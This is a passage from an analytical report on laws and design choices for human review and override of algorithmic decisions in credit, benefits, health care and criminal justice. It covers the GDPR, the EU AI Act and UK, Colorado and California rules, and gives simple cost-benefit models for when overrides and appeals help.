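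Overrides are less promising when they only reweigh facts the model has already considered. The most common reason federal probation officers gave for discretionary overrides was drug or alcohol problems, which the risk tool already scores. Other reasons, such as collecting financial penalties, had more to do with managing the case than with the risk of a new crime. A rule like Freddie Mac's, which requires lenders to bring information its system hasn't considered, would exclude many such overrides.

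Even new information helps only if it is relevant. The weaker bail judges had the same written reports as the better ones, and their decisions became less consistent when they used information the tool had left out.

People can act on a fault more easily when they can see it. Allegheny's workers had the original call and the county's records, so they could see a history of earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers trained after its arrival would do as well. The tool showed only a score. The researchers think that showing the inputs too might have exposed the fault sooner, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

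People also need to learn how their overrides turned out. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so a manager could keep making the same mistake without noticing. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers more about how their hires perform, or tying managers' pay more closely to that performance.

Feedback is harder to arrange for judges, because they hear about defendants who commit crimes after release but not about detained defendants who would have behaved. A single bad case can then influence them too much. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained many more low-risk defendants, but misconduct among the people they released did not measurably change.

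## Which laws give a right to human review, and what do they leave out?

EU, UK and some US state laws let people ask a human to reconsider a decision that a model made or influenced. Nearly all of these laws give the right to the affected person, not to a professional who disagrees with the model. Several also don't explicitly require the reviewer to have the power to change the result.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

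The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Its Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person, or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's example is an online credit application that a computer refuses without human involvement.

The article allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that these must include the same three rights.

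Suppose an EU country passed a statute authorising a model like Australia's to set levels of home care. The man of 84 could then insist on telling a human that his wife was going into hospital, but Article 22 doesn't specify what that human could do about it. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer should have authority to change the decision. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and a reviewer with that authority can do little if, as in Australia, the criteria allow only one answer.

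The word "solely" has caused more argument. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes a long-standing concern that an institution might try to escape the article by having an employee approve every result. Under the guidelines, token involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the article, but it is hard to prove that involvement is token, even when clerks almost never change a result, as in Poland's labour offices.

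The GDPR also leaves out most police and prison decisions about offenders. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for those decisions, and it would cover tools such as Catalonia's RisCanvi.

### How a credit score became a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which one company produced the credit score and another refused the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

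If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed OQ a proper explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court worked through the conditions in Article 22:

1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score did, because a computer produced it from OQ's personal data.
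3. The decision has to affect the person seriously. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The court treated the score as the decision, so it did not have to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had considered the application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* likewise concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference if staff followed the score almost every time.

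The ruling did not ban credit scores, but SCHUFA now needed one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on scoring provided one, because it regulated the use of scores, not their production.

### What the ruling means for other suppliers

The same reasoning should apply to any supplier whose output largely determines someone else's decision, such as a company that scores tenants or job applicants. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the supplier, as well as its customer, must then comply with Article 22. A contract stating that the customer makes the final decision won't be enough to avoid this duty.

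But a supplier's legal duties now depend on how its customers behave. Suppose one bank refuses 90% of applicants with low scores and another refuses only half. The same score might count as a decision at the first bank but only as advice at the second. The court set no threshold, and Mondaq treats the practical meaning of "draws strongly" as an open question.

The refusal rate can also be misleading, because careful underwriters would turn down most people with very poor scores even without seeing the scores. Borderline cases would be better evidence of how much a bank relies on the score. In any case, a supplier that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to encourage its customers to override its scores.

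Human intervention is less useful when it comes from the company that supplied the score rather than the lender. SCHUFA, like a US credit bureau, could correct OQ's data but could not grant her the loan. The ruling doesn't require the lender to reopen the application when a score changes.

### How much a supplier must explain

People can hardly contest a score if they don't know what produced it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's credit too weak.

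The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't use either. The court suggested that the company could explain how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that the assessment would have been favourable without one unpaid bill from 2022. If the bill belonged to somebody else, the customer would then know to challenge it.

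A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. SCHUFA's flat refusal would no longer be enough. The customer may never see the formula, just as Loomis in Wisconsin did not, but does get an explanation of how the result came about.

### A broader right for borrowers

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive avoids the dispute over "solely" because it applies whenever a lender's assessment of a borrower *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. If the lender refuses the loan based on such an assessment, it must tell the borrower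 about these rights.

A review by the lender is more useful than one by the credit agency because the lender can approve the loan. But the directive does not require the lender to use a different employee for the review or to depart from its usual cut-off. An employee who rechecks the score against that cut-off may well reach the same answer.

The directive does not cover mortgages and generally excludes loans above €100,000. It works through national laws, which must apply its rules from 20 November 2026, so a borrower in a country that is late generally can't use the directive itself against a private lender.

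US lenders must give reasons for a refusal, but federal law gives the borrower no comparable right to a second look.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to protecting the professional's override. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case. The systems must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

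The AI Act's duties on suppliers and institutions cover different failures. In Australia, the assessment software kept its override button after the department had told assessors not to use it for ongoing care levels. Under the Act, such a button could satisfy the supplier's duty, but the instruction not to use it would probably put the institution in breach of Article 26 if nobody else could change the result. Even then, the Act does not give the assessor a personal claim against the employer, and the institution may choose someone else as the overseer.

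Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles affected people to an explanation but not to a new decision. They can ask the institution to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's credit or their eligibility for essential public benefits, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not clearly cover a private health insurer's software for refusing claims. Simple models may fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. An older person placed too low by a hand-written points table would then lack the rights they might have had under the Act if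 a neural network had made the same error.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The requirements apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation.

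The start date for Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less certain. The article is outside the chapter that contains the delayed requirements for high-risk systems, so the right arguably began in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies them is in that chapter. Relying on Article 86 before December 2027 would therefore be risky.

Even after that date, the original Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply, but by a later deadline. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without meeting Article 14.

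### Whether Article 22 has changed

The AI omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the three regulations the omnibus amends, and the GDPR is not one of them.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the bill would stop framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The bill would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would have weakened the main argument against automating ordinary loan decisions. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), so the article that the court interpreted in SCHUFA remains in force.

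### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. They must still inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

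The strict rules still apply to sensitive information such as health records. A lender could therefore automate most refusals without consent, but a council would have less freedom to automate home care decisions because those depend on people's health.

The UK wording is clearer than the EU's about when a decision is solely automated. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee who approves every result without thinking doesn't take it outside the rules. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. But the Act doesn't set a minimum level of involvement or expressly require the reviewer to have power to change the decision.

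It is also unclear whether a UK credit agency makes a decision when it produces a score. The EU court decided SCHUFA after Brexit, so UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

### Colorado's definition of a reviewer

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, defines the reviewer's power much more precisely. It replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about lending, housing, jobs, education, insurance, health care and essential public services.

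The law covers technology whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. After an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role and the person's rights. The person may then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review".

The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer may not default to the system's output, and needs enough information to understand its limitations and the main factors behind it. Developers must supply instructions for this review where applicable, so the law binds both the model's supplier and the company that uses it.

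August draft rules from the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) give the example of a landlord who charges a tenant a higher deposit because a system gave the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the score and the data behind it, such as the tenant's rental history. The tenant could correct a mistake in that history but, under the law, could not demand a correction of the score itself. A tenant who thinks the history is accurate but the score is unfair would need human review to challenge it.

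The right has large gaps, though. Companies owe a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. A lender might argue that an hour of an employee's time is too much for a $300 loan. Most of the law does not apply to hospitals, health insurers and others covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. The law also treats insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. EPIC, a privacy organisation, points out that many industries likely to use such technology are exempt.

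Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people whose rights a company violates can't sue under it. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post.

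### When a human agrees with the machine

Colorado still has to settle how to tell whether an output influenced a decision-maker who agreed with it. The October draft presumes influence if the output concerned the person affected by the decision, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision matched it. A company can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

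Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer triggers it by agreeing with an accurate tool, even on independent grounds. Crenshaw adds that the presumption weakens the incentive to have humans review decisions at all.

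The presumption seems reasonable as a starting point, although the objection is right about what agreement can prove. Only the company can know what its reviewer read and when, and it can keep a record. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking. A false presumption also does limited harm, since it mainly requires the company to send a notice and offer a review.

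California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

A lender in California can therefore avoid the rules by giving its underwriters real authority to override the model. That may help more applicants than an appeal would, since applicants don't have to request it. But if an underwriter with that authority agrees with the model, these rules don't give the applicant a right to a second opinion.

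If the rules apply, the business must generally let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools.

### Federal pressure on the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules, and Colorado has been a main target. An executive order challenges state AI laws, according to Lowenstein Sandler. But the president cannot repeal a state law by order. To displace one, the federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

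Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's earlier law on 27 April 2026. The legislature replaced that law less than three weeks later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the new law. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's and California's rules to take effect on 1 January.

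If a federal law displaced these state laws without a similar replacement, a rejected borrower in Denver would still receive the reasons for the rejection under federal credit law but would lose the right to ask for a human review. The state laws on health coverage described earlier could also be displaced, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the federal law.

### What the professional gets

| Law | Whom it binds | Who holds the right | Does nominal human involvement escape it? | Must the reviewer have power to change the result? |
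|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The institution, and a supplier if the institution draws strongly on its score | The affected person | It shouldn't, but "solely" leaves room for dispute | Guidelines require it; the article doesn't say so |
| EU consumer credit directive | The lender | The borrower | No | Not stated, though the lender must review the loan decision |
| EU AI Act | Both | The affected person, but only to an explanation | No | Overseers must be able to override, but nobody can demand a review |
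| UK Act of 2025 | The institution | The affected person | No, the involvement must be meaningful | Not stated |
| Colorado | Both, though only the institution owes a review | The affected person | No, if the output materially influenced the decision | Yes |
| California | The business | The affected person | No, the human must pass a three-part test | Yes, if the business offers an appeal |

None of these laws gives the professional handling a case a personal right to override the model. The AI Act requires that someone be able to override it, and California rewards businesses that give that ability to the person deciding. Colorado lets the company designate anyone as the reviewer. A lender in Colorado could forbid its loan officers to depart from the model and give that power to a small review team in another city. The team might have full authority, but a mistake spotted by a loan officer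 would reach it only if the applicant asked for a review.

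## How can an override or appeal be designed so that it works?

The laws on human review leave most of the design to institutions and their regulators, who have to judge how often overriding will do good and then choose rules that keep the good overrides and discourage the bad ones.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a model denies care to some applicants and professionals override some of the denials. Let q be the share of overridden denials in which the model was wrong, B the gain from correcting a wrong denial, and C the loss from reversing a right one. The average override gains qB and loses (1 − q)C, so overrides help on average when

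qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (B + C)

If B is four times C, q must exceed 20%. Overriding can then be worthwhile even if professionals are wrong three times out of four. If C is four times B, q must exceed 80%.

Each override also takes staff time, which costs k, so the threshold rises to (C + k) / (B + C). With B at $4,000, C at $1,000 and k at $250, professionals must be right more than 25% of the time.

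A regulator should apply the test to the overrides that a particular rule would add or prevent, because the average for all overrides can look good even when the added ones do more harm than good. Suppose professionals override 100 denials and are right about 60. A looser rule leads to 50 more overrides, of which only 5 are right. The overall share that are right is still 43%, but among the added overrides, the 5 right ones gain $20,000 and the 45 wrong ones lose $45,000, even before staff time is counted.

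An institution can estimate q by checking a sample of cases. The ratio of B to C is a policy choice, like a court system's choice of how many people to detain to prevent one missed hearing.

### When someone else should decide

Unlike a free override, escalation involves a reviewer, who will stop some bad changes but also some good ones. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of the good changes, rejects 80% of the bad ones and costs $100 per case. The table shows the net gain from 100 proposed changes, excluding the professional's time.

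| Share of proposed changes that are right | B = $4,000, C = $1,000: free override | Same values: escalation | B = $1,000, C = $4,000: free override | Same values: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $46,000 | −$300,000 | −$56,000 |
| 50% | $150,000 | $160,000 | −$150,000 | −$5,000 |
| 80% | $300,000 | $274,000 | $0 | $46,000 |

Escalating disagreements to a reviewer works better than letting professionals override the model freely when the losses the reviewer prevents exceed the gains the reviewer blocks plus the cost of the review. If wrong denials do more harm than wrong approvals, escalation is better only when professionals are right less than about 58% of the time. If wrong approvals do more harm, escalation is better until professionals are right about 94% of the time.

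Delay can change which option is best. If waiting for the reviewer does an average of $500 of harm per case, escalation is never the best option under the first set of values. Either free override or leaving the model's output unchanged does better.

### Limits on direction and number

The same test explains why an institution might allow overrides in only one direction. Overriding an approval gains C if the approval was wrong and loses B if it was right, so q must exceed B / (B + C). If B is four times C, overriding denials is worthwhile when professionals are right more than 20% of the time, but overriding approvals is worthwhile only when they are right more than 80% of the time. This supports a one-directional rule like the one in the Australian Senate's bill.

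But when the budget is fixed, C includes the care that the next person in the queue doesn't get. A less rigid rule would also let professionals lower a result, but only with a second signature and notice to the affected person.

An institution could also limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) finds that the best rule for a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides is to use one only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it for later. Suppose a caseworker has two cases left and one override. Half of all cases offer no gain from overriding, and the rest offer an average gain of 10. Saving the override is worth 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first case only if the gain there is at least 5. If a few cases offer enormous gains, the caseworker should be more willing to save the override.

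Real caseworkers may not ration overrides that way. In homelessness records from St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers departed from the usual assignment most on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. They also shifted their overrides towards types of housing where departures had recently freed places. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Still, a yearly quota could leave no overrides for a family that asks for help in the eleventh month. A high number of overrides would be safer as a trigger for closer review than as a hard limit.

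### Reasons, signatures and first impressions

Requiring written reasons for an override lets others check it, but the paperwork may deter small corrections that would have been right. It's hard to tell how many, because offices that require long justifications also differ from other offices in workload and culture. An institution could find out by giving randomly chosen teams a shorter form and auditing the overrides from those teams and the rest.

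*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) proposes requiring officials who hear appeals to explain in detail how they relied on an automated decision, and training them on automation bias. If agreeing and disagreeing with the model each required a sentence of explanation, agreeing would no longer take less paperwork. Australia completes 40,000 assessments in a month, so at one minute each, the explanations would take about 670 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. That would add little to assessments that can last three hours each, though people could soon start pasting in the same sentence.

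A second signature makes favouritism harder because two people must agree to it. But it doesn't guarantee better decisions. US federal probation officers needed a supervisor's approval for every override, and the overrides still made the risk levels less accurate. Requiring the second signature only for large changes would save time. Where delay is dangerous, the change could take effect at once and the second person could check it afterwards, much as pilots report a departure from a clearance after the emergency.

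Another option is to have professionals record their own judgment before they see the model's output. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think through a case first reduced overreliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured how much a model's advice influenced pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. On average, they moved about halfway from their independent estimate towards the AI's, whether or not the move made them more accurate. An expert who would have said 40% might say 50% after seeing the AI's 60%. The AI's advice appeared to influence them more under time pressure.

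People who judge first can still change their minds afterwards, but the record then shows when they did and whether it helped. However, someone has to assess each case fully, which removes much of the time the model was meant to save. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests having humans approve individual decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and monitor the rest. People could judge first in those same high-value or vulnerable cases, and in a random sample of routine ones.

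### Reviewers who gain from the result

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for a person to reduce a risk reliably. The person must have an action available that would avert the risk, be able to carry it out, know when it is needed, and want to do it. Most rules on overrides deal with reviewers' power and knowledge, but pay affects whether reviewers want to override the model.

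In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a contractor earns money only from refusals. CMS lets contractors refuse a request because of technical errors, and its main conditions for payment exclude those refusals only when certain basic data are missing. A flat fee for each review would remove the reward for refusing, but it would still reward contractors for rushing.

Independent reviewers may know less about the programme, and they may approve too readily if they have no responsibility for the budget. An institution can address both problems by publishing the criteria and checking a sample of approvals as well as refusals.

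### An appeal the affected person can win

A right to appeal is of little use without access to the evidence. Stewart (2026) analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that people who couldn't get the evidence won only 9% of the time. People with access may have had stronger cases to begin with. But someone who knows only that their risk score was 0.73 can't check it or test what would have changed it.

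Citron gives an example from Colorado's benefits system. A woman of 60 loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law allows homeless people larger income deductions, which can increase their food stamps, but the system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misread the stay with her sister, or the programmers may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives. The answer to whether she was a "beggar", a question no policy required, may also have affected the result. The system kept no record that could show why it reached that result.

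Citron wants every such system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, including who entered the facts. The woman could then correct a wrong fact or show that the rule itself was illegal.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-wide regulation. It classifies appeal systems by whether they set precise rules or open standards, and whether they emphasise procedure or establish substantive rights. WISeR's resubmissions follow fairly precise procedures, with deadlines and a call on request. Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to an open standard, because it gives people a right to contest a decision but doesn't specify how.

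Precise rules are easier to use without a lawyer, and a regulator can check whether an institution followed them. But an institution can follow every step and still refuse. A procedural right would get the 84-year-old man a hearing about his wife's stay in hospital, while a substantive right could entitle him to more care if he showed that he would be alone at night.

Somebody also has to decide what an appellant receives while waiting. Bellovin's *Contestability* cites the US Supreme Court decision *Goldberg v. Kelly*, under which welfare payments continue until the recipient has had due process. Continuing payment protects people who would otherwise run out of money before the hearing, and makes delay expensive for the institution. It does less for new applicants, who have no earlier payment to continue.

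The override test also applies to paying for provisional care during an appeal, with B and C now standing for the gain and loss from each month of that care. When B is four times C, paying helps on average if more than 20% of appeals succeed. In Australia, about 59% of the reviews that clearly reached a decision on the merits changed the result. Automatic payment would probably attract weaker appeals, but even if none of the extra appeals succeeded, the total number would have to triple to bring the success rate just below 20%.

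Automatically approving requests that the institution hasn't decided by a deadline would also discourage delay. CMS's three-day limit alone didn't prevent the backlog in New Jersey. In Texas, the contractor reportedly approved 84% of requests after human review. If all of those deserved approval, automatically approving late requests would do more good than refusing them, unless the harm of a wrong approval (C) were more than 5.25 times the benefit of a correct one (B).

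But an overloaded reviewer can meet the deadline by refusing everything, and contractors paid for refusals would have even more reason to. Automatic approval therefore works best when reviewers earn nothing by refusing and must give specific reasons for each refusal. It doesn't suit decisions where a wrong approval could be disastrous, such as whether to release a dangerous prisoner. In those cases, a missed deadline could instead send the decision to someone else.

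### Gold cards for a good record

Exemptions for professionals with a good record, like WISeR's, are called "gold carding". They save time for both sides and let reviewers concentrate on other doctors. Texas adopted gold carding for health insurers in 2021, but only 3% of health providers qualified, according to MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*. The law also covers only about a fifth of the state's insurance market.

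A revised Texas law, in force since September 2025, bases exemptions on a year of requests instead of six months and requires insurers to report how many exemptions they grant. It keeps the 90% approval threshold and requires at least five requests for a given service. With exactly five, a single refusal lowers the rate to 80%, below the threshold. A doctor whose requests each have a 90% chance of approval would get all five approved only 59% of the time.

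WISeR requires ten requests but counts them across all its services, so a doctor can have one refused and still qualify. Chance still matters a lot. A doctor whose requests each had an 80% chance of approval would qualify 38% of the time. At the 62% initial approval rate reported in Texas, that would fall to about 6%. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) also predicts that many doctors in specialties with frequent refusals, such as pain management, will be unable to meet the threshold at first.

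Contractors may set a lower approval-rate threshold. The American College of Radiology (ACR), citing Washington's contractor, reported that doctors with an average approval rate of 80% or more should have received a notice. In Texas, the threshold is at least 90%, according to APMA's *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026). Two equally good doctors in different states may therefore get different results.

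Ravi Gupta, who studies prior authorization at Johns Hopkins, told MDedge that large medical groups have more staff to help them qualify for exemption, and that exempt doctors may become "more indiscriminate" about what they recommend. Random checks can catch a large change like this. If 30% of an exempt doctor's claims didn't qualify, checking ten at random would find at least one 97% of the time. But ten checks can't reliably distinguish a doctor with 5% bad claims from one with 10%.

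### Checking agreements and correcting the model

An institution that audits only overrides teaches its staff that agreeing with the model is safe. It also misses the wrong results that nobody changed. Suppose staff override 50 of 1,000 results. Auditors check all 50 and a random 200 of the other 950, without seeing what the model or the professional concluded. If they find 10 errors among the 200, staff probably missed about 48 errors among the 950, though the number could plausibly be from about 25 to 85. The auditors can estimate q from the 50 overrides.

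Such an audit is expensive, and independent experts can disagree about the right answer. It is still the most useful safeguard here, because without it a regulator can't tell whether to encourage or restrict overrides.

Overrides can also show where the model needs fixing. If staff override 2% of results overall, one would expect about 4 overrides among 200 results for people with a certain disease. If there are 30, the model may be wrong about that disease, or staff may share a mistaken belief about it. A regulator could require the institution to investigate such a cluster within a fixed time, then correct the model or publish its reasons for not changing it.

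Override records need enough detail to reveal clusters of similar overrides. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes tagging each override with its reason, the model version and the relevant policy. In its example, an insurance reviewer also records whether they changed the decision or only its explanation in the letter. Many changed decisions under one policy clause suggest that the clause is ambiguous or the model lacks information. Many rewritten explanations may only mean that the letter template is unclear.

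*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) suggests using clinicians' overrides to train the model directly. Later patients could then benefit from a doctor's knowledge, but the model would also learn any mistakes that doctors share, so an institution should audit the overrides before training on them.

Citron's test suites are a slower and safer method. Independent policy experts write hypothetical cases with known right answers, including unusual ones, and the agency runs them through the software before launch and whenever the policy changes. The agency could add new cases to the suite after each confirmed cluster of overrides.

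Correcting the system can also justify an appeal that would seem too expensive if it helped only one person. US courts weigh the value of extra procedure against its cost, and Citron argues that they should count the future errors it would prevent. Expert testimony about one child's lost health coverage can be worth the expense if it exposes a programming mistake that affects thousands of other families.

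### The return of favouritism

The hardest objection to answer is that overrides bring back the problems the model was meant to solve. One is the inconsistency between assessors that Australia's health department objected to. Officials may also favour people they like, and applicants may learn which story leads to an exception. Coglianese and Lai stress in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human administrators make errors too, some of them disastrous.

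Citron accepts part of this objection. Mistakes in software may help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official consistently harms the same group. She would automate decisions when consistency matters more than discretion, or when human bias is a greater danger than automation bias. But she wouldn't automate policies that let people raise circumstances the software can't anticipate. Where officials keep their discretion, the system can list the factors they should consider and require them to record how they weighed each one.

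These records help prevent favouritism only if someone examines them. The institution can compare how often assessors override the model for similar applicants of different races or from different towns. It can also require assessors to ask every applicant whether the form missed anything important, so that an exception doesn't depend on who is asked.

An institution could limit inconsistency by letting an assessor change a result by one level on their own and requiring a second signature for larger changes. It could also assign cases at random within an office. If one assessor then overrides 2% of results and another overrides 20%, differences in their caseloads are unlikely to explain the gap, and a supervisor should find out who is right.

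Gaming is harder to prevent, because applicants and professionals adapt to whatever the rules reward. Random audits help, and so does requiring evidence of the missing fact, such as a letter confirming the wife's hospital admission. But requirements that are too strict would exclude people who are telling the truth but can't prove it. Removing the override doesn't end gaming, since an assessor can still adjust the answers on the form.

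Any of these rules will leave some inconsistency. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how often the overrides are right and how much harm the model's errors would do if left uncorrected.

### The main systems compared

| System | Direction of override | Reasons or sign-off | Deadline or interim result | Later review or correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian aged care tool | None for ongoing care levels; the Senate's bill would allow increases | A delegate checks the answers but can't change the level | The person has 28 days to request a review | The department reconsiders its own decisions; an independent review of the algorithms is due in 2027 |
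| FHA mortgage scorecard | Underwriters may approve a "Refer" and must downgrade some "Accepts" | The underwriter documents any compensating factors and certifies the credit review | The lender must generally send a rejection notice within 30 days | The borrower can dispute credit data but has no right to a second decision |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Pilots may refuse an RA if obeying would endanger the aircraft, but may not manoeuvre the opposite way | None beforehand | Pilots must respond immediately | Radar and flight recorders show how pilots responded |
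| Medicare's WISeR pilot | The contractor's clinician may approve what the software would refuse | A clinician reviews every refusal, and the letter explains it | Three days, or two if urgent | Unlimited resubmissions; appeals only after a denied claim; exemption for doctors with good records |
| Medication alerts | Clinicians may prescribe anyway, unless the alert is mandatory | Often a reason from a menu | The override takes effect at once | Researchers have reviewed samples of overrides |
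| New Jersey pretrial assessment | Judges may depart either way | The order must explain a release decision that goes against the recommendation | In *Mercedes*, the defendant stayed in detention during the State's appeal | A higher court can demand the missing explanation |
| Spain's VioGén | Police may raise the level but have no rule for lowering it | Officers need signs of danger that the form doesn't cover | Police send the file to court within 72 hours | Police reassess within 72 hours to 90 days, depending on the case, and the level can then fall |
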